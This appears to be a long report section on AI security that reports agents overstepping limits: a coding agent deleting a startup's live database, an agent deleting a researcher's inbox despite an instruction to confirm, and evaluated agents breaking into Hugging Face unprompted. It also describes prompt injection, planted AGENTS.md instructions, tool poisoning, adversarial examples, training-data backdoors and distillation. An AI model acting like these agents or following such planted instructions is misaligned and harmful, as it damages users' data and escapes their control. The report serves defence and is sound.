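The adaptive results come from tests with a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues allowed plenty of computing power and gave the search each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. The results don't show that nine out of ten ordinary attacks would get past one of these filters when a company uses it. The researchers consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts.

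In one scenario of the human competition, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, from 11.1% to 0.4%. For GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. In the scenario with another defence, PromptGuard, the share rose for five of the six models. Each comparison covers a single pair of tasks, so these results don't establish that PromptGuard helped the attackers, but they show no consistent protection either. The participants eventually beat every challenge. On a subset where the researchers compared people with an automated search, people collectively succeeded in every case and the search succeeded in 69%.

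### Limiting what a deceived model can do

In their 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues present CaMeL, a system designed to prevent harm even when an attacker deceives the model. It separates planning from reading. Suppose a user asks the meeting agent to send the notes from Tuesday's meeting to the person who requested them, whose address is in the notes.

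1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: open the notes, find the address, send the notes there.
2. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its origin and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the notes to go only to people who attended the meeting.

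An instruction planted in the notes may cause the reading model to return the attacker's address. It cannot add a step that deletes files, because the planning model never received the notes. The policy can also stop the email to the attacker, since the address came from an untrusted document and does not belong to anyone who attended.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data cannot change which steps the program contains, and that every tool call obeys the policies. This holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, provided the interpreter is correct, the policies are sensible and the user's request is honest. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence.

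That loss seems modest for a guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks may not resemble a particular business's tasks. The loss should be greatest where the right steps depend on what the data contains. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever Bob's email asks", a planner that cannot read Bob's email has almost nothing to base a plan on. Someone also has to write the policies. If these are so strict that the system keeps asking for approval, users may start approving requests without looking.

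CaMeL also does not stop attacks that change only what the user reads. If planted text makes the reading model write a false summary of a contract, the summary may still reach the user through steps and data flows that are all allowed. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, some features of which make it hard to prove where information flows. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security.

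Other developers have taken up the general approach. Microsoft has built FIDES, a system that controls the flow of information by fixed rules, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Designs like these apply containment to individual values, which is finer control than deciding whether an agent may send email at all.

### How often attacks on recent models succeed

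Most deployed agents still rely heavily on the model's own resistance to injected instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models in a public competition. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

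Rates this low can mislead because attackers can try again. The earlier formula, by which a 1% success rate becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts, assumes that attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that almost any attack works in some situations, while nothing the attacker tries works in others.

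Newer models do much better on Gray Swan's benchmark, a set of attacks that the company selected from its public competitions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives Claude Fable 5.1 an attack success rate of 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

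These scores depend heavily on the choice of attacks. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results and changed some test conditions. The benchmark also uses fixed attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticised.

Anthropic therefore commissioned tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Shade had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario. For web browsing, Anthropic reused attacks first generated against an older model, with ten attempts at each scenario. The extra safeguards in the table are probes that scan incoming content for injected instructions and, for browsing, also a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

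| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
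| Browsing the web | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The coding figures do not reflect the risk in ordinary use. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because Shade had practised on the same scenarios Anthropic used to measure it. But the figures also show that a safeguard may help little against a persistent attacker. The probes cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by more than three quarters, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

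Most of the weakness came from the surrounding system. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter for requests that look like hacking, and when the filter flags one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so this result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance. Still, a safeguard against one kind of misuse increased exposure to another, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

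In the browsing test, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded with the safeguards on. This is the best evidence for the view that the problem is nearly solved. However, the attacks came from tests on Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to these safeguards. The result shows good protection against strong existing attacks, but not how the product would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

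Models have become more resistant to these attacks, but unevenly. Earlier in 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that attacks on a model operating a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In September, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded. The test conditions may have changed in between, but that alone can't easily explain so large a drop. However, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this under a reassuring headline. The most capable model is also not always the most resistant. In the browsing attempts without safeguards, 0.28% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, about a tenth of the rate for Fable 5.1.

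### Attacks outside the laboratory

All these figures come from tests in which people tried to break a system for research, prizes or pay. To find out what real attackers do, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month, and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of hidden instructions, used a Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and reviewed the results by hand.

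Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts included pranks that changed an assistant's tone, instructions to promote a business, and instructions meant to keep AI systems off a site. One page was designed to lure AI readers to another page that never finished loading. A small number of attempts were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete the files on a visitor's machine. Google judged these malicious attempts unsophisticated and found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

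The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the growth could be from a very small base. Google's search for familiar phrases was also better suited to finding crude attacks, since it misses attackers who avoid those phrases. The archive it searched leaves out most social media and contains no private email or company documents, where someone with a particular victim in mind would plant an instruction. The survey is good evidence that the public web was not full of advanced attacks in early 2026, but weak evidence about targeted ones.

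Attackers plant files where programmers and their tools will open them. Google Cloud describes a project file, disguised as part of a coding challenge, that causes malicious code to download and run when someone opens the project. An analyst confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to an attacker it was already tracking. However, the editing software processes the file directly, so the attack does not depend on deceiving a model.

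A case from October 2026 comes closer to the attack researchers had warned about. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a file named AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions for a project. This one looked like dull engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's agent Codex to install a malicious software package. The customer's coding agent tried to install the package, and Forever's software stopped it.

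The company's researchers then reproduced the attack, mostly with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. Codex ran the planted commands in more than 90% of attempts. It also changed settings for the whole computer, so later sessions in other folders would run the attacker's command too. The researchers wrote their own file to test Anthropic's Claude Code. In about half of the attempts, Claude Code redirected its traffic to a server they controlled, which gave them the user's login token.

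Only the file and the blocked installation are evidence of an attack outside the laboratory, since the success rates and the stolen token come from laboratory tests. The researchers never established how the file reached the customer. They assume that a website saved it, because browsers can put a file in the Downloads folder without asking, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* makes clear that this is a guess. Forever also sells protection against such attacks. Even so, the case shows that someone outside a laboratory wrote instructions for a coding agent, and that an agent began to carry them out.

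According to Forever, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since agents are supposed to follow instruction files in the folder where they work. OpenAI took a similar view of an attack that NVIDIA demonstrated, in which a compromised software library wrote a malicious AGENTS.md file. It concluded that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library, which is reasonable because an attacker who controls the library can already run code on the machine. But if a website can deliver the file, as Forever suspects, an attacker with no previous access to the machine gains it through the agent.

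Forever advises users never to start an agent in the Downloads folder, and to leave approval steps and other restrictions switched on. About half of its customers run an agent in that folder at least occasionally, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, and Claude Code alone had started there more than 1,300 times.

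## Attacks on models, training data and suppliers

The file in the Downloads folder affected an agent while it was running, but attackers can also act long before that, by planting material in a model's training data or supplying a tool that the agent uses. Others try to copy the model or extract private data from it. Much of this happens on computers that the deploying organisation does not control, so the organisation may see only the effects, or nothing. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) warn in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that a defence that works at one stage of a system's life may be irrelevant at another.

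| Attack | What the attacker touches, and when | What the deploying organisation can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A single input, during use | A wrong answer, if someone checks it |
| Data poisoning | Training data, before or during training | Very little, unless it trains the model itself |
| Backdoor | The model's learned behaviour, during training; a trigger sets it off later | The harmful action, but not the hidden behaviour |
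| Data extraction | The model's answers, during use | Leaks of its own data, if it tests for them |
| Distillation | The model's answers, in bulk | Usually nothing, because only the provider sees all the traffic |
| Dishonest provider | The model or its answers, at any time | Some false answers, but not misuse of data |
| Malicious tool | The tool's code or description, at installation or later | Problems in code and text that it can read |

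### Small changes that fool a model

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. The best-known targets are classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as face recognition systems. Given an input *x* whose correct answer is *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that solves

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

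where *f* is the model, *L* measures its error and *ε* limits the size of the change. For a photograph, the limit might be that no pixel value moves by more than 1% of its range, which few people would notice.

Researchers disagree about why such small changes work. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) lists several explanations. The simplest is that models behave almost linearly over short distances, so the error changes by roughly the sum of many tiny effects, one for each number in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If moving any one of them by 1% of its range changed the error by 0.0001, random noise would hardly matter, because the increases and decreases would mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the model could push every number in the harmful direction and raise the error by 15. On the logarithmic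 scale that developers commonly use, each unit of error divides the probability the model gives the correct answer by about 2.7, so an increase of 15 would reduce that probability to almost zero. A system that passes every test with randomly noisy images can therefore still fail against an attacker.

The attacker often doesn't need access to the target. Rescorla explains that they can work out the change on another model that does a similar job, then use it on the target. This is called transferability. One of the explanations Halder and colleagues list helps account for it. Models learn some features that predict the right answer but mean nothing to people, such as a faint texture common in pictures of rifles. Two models trained on similar pictures may both rely on that texture, so a change to it fools both. Keeping a model's weights secret is therefore only a partial defence.

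Some of these attacks use physical objects. Rescorla cites a pair of glasses that fooled face recognition systems and a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. Nobody knows how to prevent such attacks, and he thinks complete prevention may be impossible. If an office door uses face recognition, a successful attack appears in the log only as an authorised employee arriving. The same attack would not work on a badge reader, but it might work on a second camera that uses a similar model.

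### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in training data to change how the model behaves. The aim is often to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

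They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

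The number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training text because the number determines how much work the attacker has to do. If an attack needed 0.1% of the training text, larger models would be harder to attack: the attacker would have to plant about 7,000 documents of this length to poison the smallest model and about 155,000 to poison the largest. If 250 documents are enough at any size, the attacker's work stays the same while developers collect text from more and more places where someone could plant it.

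Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. The clean text also hardly ever contains the trigger, so it probably does little to teach the model a different response. The poisoned share of the training text, *r*, does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder and colleagues found that the loss of general quality, Δ, follows Δ ≈ *C* · *r*ᵃ, where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained.

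A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to measure but of limited use to a criminal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues also tested two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They planted the other during fine-tuning, and it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into a product.

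### From a web page to a working backdoor

Planting poisoned material in training data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites research in which poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset, would have cost about $60. For text, getting the material past developers' filters may be harder than planting it.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely text that an attacker posts in public comment sections is to end up in pretraining data. The researchers examined 181,857 pages from the web archive Common Crawl and simulated the attack, without posting anything on live sites.

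1. About 3.4% of the pages had comments.
2. On 71.9% of those pages, the planted text survived conversion to plain text.
3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Together these give a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. One who skipped pages without comments would need about 6,300, if the sites allowed the posts and the crawler visited the pages. Automated posting could make either number of attempts.

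Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks of the kind Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Rewriting may therefore stop the attack researchers have studied most closely but not one that reads like normal writing.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining data would survive fine-tuning and make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned, then fine-tuned the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. In the most effective version, the poisoned documents looked like routine technical notes and stated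 the backdoor's rule as a fact. The trigger was any file path that contained a certain company's name. The victim's own request would supply the trigger, so the attacker would not need access to the system.

When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A string of rare characters was a much weaker trigger, with a rate of 10.5% for the largest agent.

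These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the figure fell to 1.4%. The well-known figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore should not be applied to attacks on agents. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more for this kind of backdoor.

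Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable, but Graf and colleagues found the reverse when the poison was a general preference for one company over a competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the planted preference, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may have corrected this preference more easily because it had no trigger. Neither group tested models close to the size of the leading ones, so it is not known how the risk changes at that scale.

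An organisation testing one of the poisoned agents would probably notice nothing. The 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), developers can remove suspicious documents before training or limit their influence during it. The methods it describes for detecting poisoning after training require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

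Those customers can still watch what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to run a command before it causes this kind of harm. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend isolating agents, limiting which commands they may run and having a person confirm risky ones. These controls protect less if the backdoor makes a coding agent write subtly flawed software, a case the researchers did not test.

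### Private data in a model's answers

A model can reveal personal data from its training text or from material it receives during use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) calls the first memorisation and the second disclosure. To test for memorisation, an auditor can give the model the words that came before an email address in its training text and see whether it supplies the address. To test for disclosure, the auditor puts an address into the model's input and tries to make the model reveal it.

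Researchers at a company that audits AI systems grade memorisation more strictly than disclosure. They give the worst severity rating when a model reveals memorised data in 30% of trials, but for disclosure the threshold is 60%. They reason that someone who types personal data into a system has some idea of the exposure, while a person whose details were in the training text may have none.

Published results for GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023, illustrate how a model can disclose email addresses. The model revealed none when testers simply asked. When testers added one example of a model disclosing such data, it revealed addresses in 51% of trials, and with three examples, it did so in 84%. These figures are too old to describe current models, but they show how a simple test can miss a serious weakness.

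An organisation can check for disclosure by adding invented customer records to its own system and having testers try to extract them. Memorisation is harder to check because the organisation rarely knows what data the provider trained the model on. Organisations should also expect users to obtain the system prompt. Rescorla notes that researchers have repeatedly got commercial products to reveal their system prompts. He cites advice from OWASP, a software security organisation, that developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret, so it should not contain passwords.

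### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor collects the answers without permission. The competitor never obtains the weights, but its own model learns to imitate the original.

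Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers for use in training |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding and computer vision |
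| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

A single request in such a campaign, such as one asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, can look harmless. The provider notices the attack when tens of thousands of variations arrive from accounts that share payment methods or timing. Anthropic says it linked the campaigns to the companies through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

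OpenAI made a similar accusation in a letter to a US House committee on 12 February 2026. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Rescorla notes that DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes no such training but does say that the model's pre-training data may have included text from other AI models.

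In September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. At least one detail looks wrong. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. China has rejected the accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

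The accusers have their own interests, since they compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. That bears on whether their complaint is fair, but not on whether the campaigns took place, and the companies have given fairly specific evidence that they did.

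Defences seem to have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which is more useful for training than a final answer alone. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the results come from internal evaluations and that Anthropic does not know how long the protection will last. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign buyers purchase conversation logs from legitimate accounts, which the provider can hardly detect because the original requests came from real customers.

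Those customers bear some of the cost of these defences. Since 24 September, according to Clubic, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the user did nothing wrong. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company says its false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a business that sends a million legitimate ones could have up to 1,000 blocked.

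### What a supplier can see and change

The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. This may be a sensible defence, but a provider that follows the advice will sometimes give worse answers without saying so. A company that uses a model to grade tens of thousands of similar essays could look much like a distiller, and might receive altered grades that it could not tell from ordinary mistakes.

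A provider that hosts a model sees everything the customer sends and can replace the model's answer to a particular question without running the model. Testing the service offers limited protection, because a dishonest provider could recognise the test or change the service afterwards. Rescorla argues that the danger is greatest with agents, since a provider can use any passwords or credit cards the user has given the agent.

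Even legitimate providers can shape answers in ways users would object to. Rescorla's examples include Chinese models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and a period when developers had tuned Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to praise Musk effusively. A provider could also tune a model to keep people talking longer, as social networks do with their recommendations. Customers can catch crude cases by comparing several providers' answers, but many questions have no single correct answer to compare against.

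A customer who runs an open-weight model locally avoids later changes by the provider, but the model may still contain a backdoor. The weights reflect the combined effect of all the training, and no single weight represents "obey this trigger". Testing every possible trigger is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Access to the weights allows detection methods that customers of hosted models cannot use, and governments fund research on these methods, but a clean result would not prove that a model is safe.

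Rescorla observes that even open-source programs are very hard to verify. But a reviewer who suspects one function in a program can read it and see what it does, which nobody can yet do reliably with a model's weights.

### Tools and add-ons

A model from a trustworthy provider can still receive malicious instructions through its tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server offers tools to the agent and describes what each one does. In tool poisoning, a form of prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the wrapper passes to the model. Agent skills carry a similar risk because they are packages of instructions for particular tasks.

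The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports these results for components that Ox flagged as suspicious:

| Finding | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged agent skills |
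|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs during installation or loading | 16% | 0% |
| Instructions to send data out | Not given | 44% |

Ox sells software security products and gains from concern about these threats. The percentages are shares of the components Ox flagged, so they do not mean that 22% of all MCP servers contain such attacks. The magazine does not report how many components Ox flagged. The study is evidence that attackers use instructions as well as code, but it is weaker evidence of how often a company will encounter a malicious tool.

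Ox found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It also found that 67% of the servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where customers cannot verify which code is running. And 82% were malicious in the first version that Ox observed, so a company that only watched for suspicious updates would have missed them. A company would have to examine each tool before connecting it, and give any tool on someone else's server only data that it could accept losing.

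### Losses outside the laboratory

Distillation is the best documented of these attacks. Anthropic cannot precisely quantify how much it improved the three companies' models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, although the company's head of threat intelligence called the gains "substantial". Clubic reports that Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight the campaigns.

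Malicious tools are also a current threat. Ox found its examples in public collections, and in the Codex case an agent started to install a malicious package. Neither source gives a figure for losses.

People already try to poison training data, mostly by cruder means than backdoors. Rescorla describes Russia's "Pravda" network, which publishes large amounts of disinformation for AI developers to collect. Artists can alter their pictures with the programs Nightshade and Glaze to make them less useful for training image generators.

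The evidence on adversarial examples and on backdoors planted through the web still comes mainly from experiments. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, and Hu and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves. The lack of known victims is less reassuring for backdoors than for adversarial examples. A guard may notice when an adversarial example opens a door for the wrong person, but a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. Even after the trigger appears, a company that found the malicious command in its logs might well blame a planted instruction and keep using the same model.

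## Excessive permissions and unintended actions by agents

The damage from a harmful command depends largely on what the agent's owner has allowed it to do, whether the command comes from a backdoor, a planted instruction or an ordinary mistake. Agents also cause harm that no attacker intended, and tighter permissions limit this as well.

### Five categories of risk

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories.

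| Category | What goes wrong | The agencies' example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or an attacker takes over its identity | A procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts |
| Design and configuration | The surrounding system checks permissions at the wrong time, or fails to separate agents from one another | A support agent keeps relying on permissions checked at start-up after an attacker has compromised one of its components |
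| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys a harmful request | An update agent deletes firewall logs because an insider asks it to |
| Structure | Connections between agents and tools spread or amplify a fault | Agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and the logs do not reveal which one made the error |

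One way to tell the categories apart is to ask what would have prevented the harm. If the agent never needed the access it misused, it is a privilege problem. If the agent needed the access but software should have rechecked the permission before each use, it is a design problem. If the permissions and checks were reasonable and the agent still chose a harmful approach, it is a behaviour problem. Structural problems appear only when agents or tools that work acceptably alone are connected. Accountability problems delay the discovery of an error and make the next one harder to prevent, though they don't cause the original error.

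Real incidents often involve several kinds of problem. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database in April 2026 should have been able to damage only a test environment. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, access tokens with broad permissions let it reach the live system, which is a privilege problem. There were also two design problems: the cloud provider, Railway, let a single request delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume. The agent's decision to delete anything was a behavioural problem. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

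Jer Crane of PocketOS emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model's decision. Someone else could reasonably emphasize the decision instead, so the categories are more useful for finding fixes than for counting incidents.

### The confused deputy

The agencies' procurement example describes how a person with few rights can misuse an agent that has many.

1. An organisation wants an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors without delay. It grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment.
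2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.
3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses. The tool may have no right to pay anyone.
4. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own rights, so it changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not.
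5. The financial system checks whether the agent may approve payments, finds that it may, and records an ordinary transaction.

This makes the agent a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to its own directory to keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user gave the compiler the name of that file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

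The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and could not specify which it was using for a given action. Hardy proposed using a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they had the right to change themselves.

In procurement, Hardy's remedy would require each payment request to carry the requester's own authority. The financial system would refuse a request from the compromised tool because the tool has no authority to pay. This is harder to arrange for a language model than for Hardy's compiler, which used the file name at one known point in its code. A model combines text from many sources, and often nobody can establish which source led to a particular payment. CaMeL and similar systems try to recover that information by labelling each value with its origin.

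The same gap explains why the audit log looks legitimate. An entry might accurately read "procurement agent, payment approved, $18,000, permitted". The log records which account acted and that it had permission, but not whose request caused the action. When a thief uses a stolen password, investigators may notice a login from an unfamiliar place, but they don't get that clue here because the procurement agent works from its usual server at its usual hours.

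The agencies also recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. An investigator could then find the compromised tool's output just before the payment. But the agencies warn that such logs become very large and repetitive, so they may be more useful for explaining a loss than for stopping one.

### What an extra permission costs

A calculation with invented figures shows how much permissions matter. Suppose an agent processes 10,000 emails a year, one in 1,000 is hostile, and 1% of the hostile ones succeed. The expected number of compromises is

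10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years on average. If the agent can only read email, suppose a compromise costs $1,000, perhaps because a false summary misleads someone. The expected loss is then $100 a year. If the agent can also send and delete email, suppose a compromise costs $500,000. The expected loss is now $50,000 a year, although the model, the emails and the attackers are the same.

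To reduce the second agent's expected loss to $100 by improving the model alone, a developer would have to cut the share of hostile emails that succeed from 1% to 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

The average does not show that the company would lose nothing in most years and $500,000 in a bad one, which a small business might not survive. The calculation also assumes that the number of hostile emails stays the same, but attackers who learn that an agent can send email have more reason to target it. An agent that can open web addresses is also not truly read-only, because the addresses it opens can carry data out of the company.

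A company might still accept the larger figure if sending and deleting saved more than $49,900 a year in staff time. It could also keep much of the benefit at less risk by having the agent write drafts for a person to send and move unwanted email to a folder that the company empties after 30 days.

These figures leave out accidents. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and Yue had to intervene physically after her remote attempts to stop it failed. Yan (2026) concludes from the incident, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that an instruction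 in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Yue's instruction was text in the model's input. A wrapper that held every deletion until she approved it would have worked even when the model did not follow her instruction.

### An attack without an outside attacker

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No outsider had told them to. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

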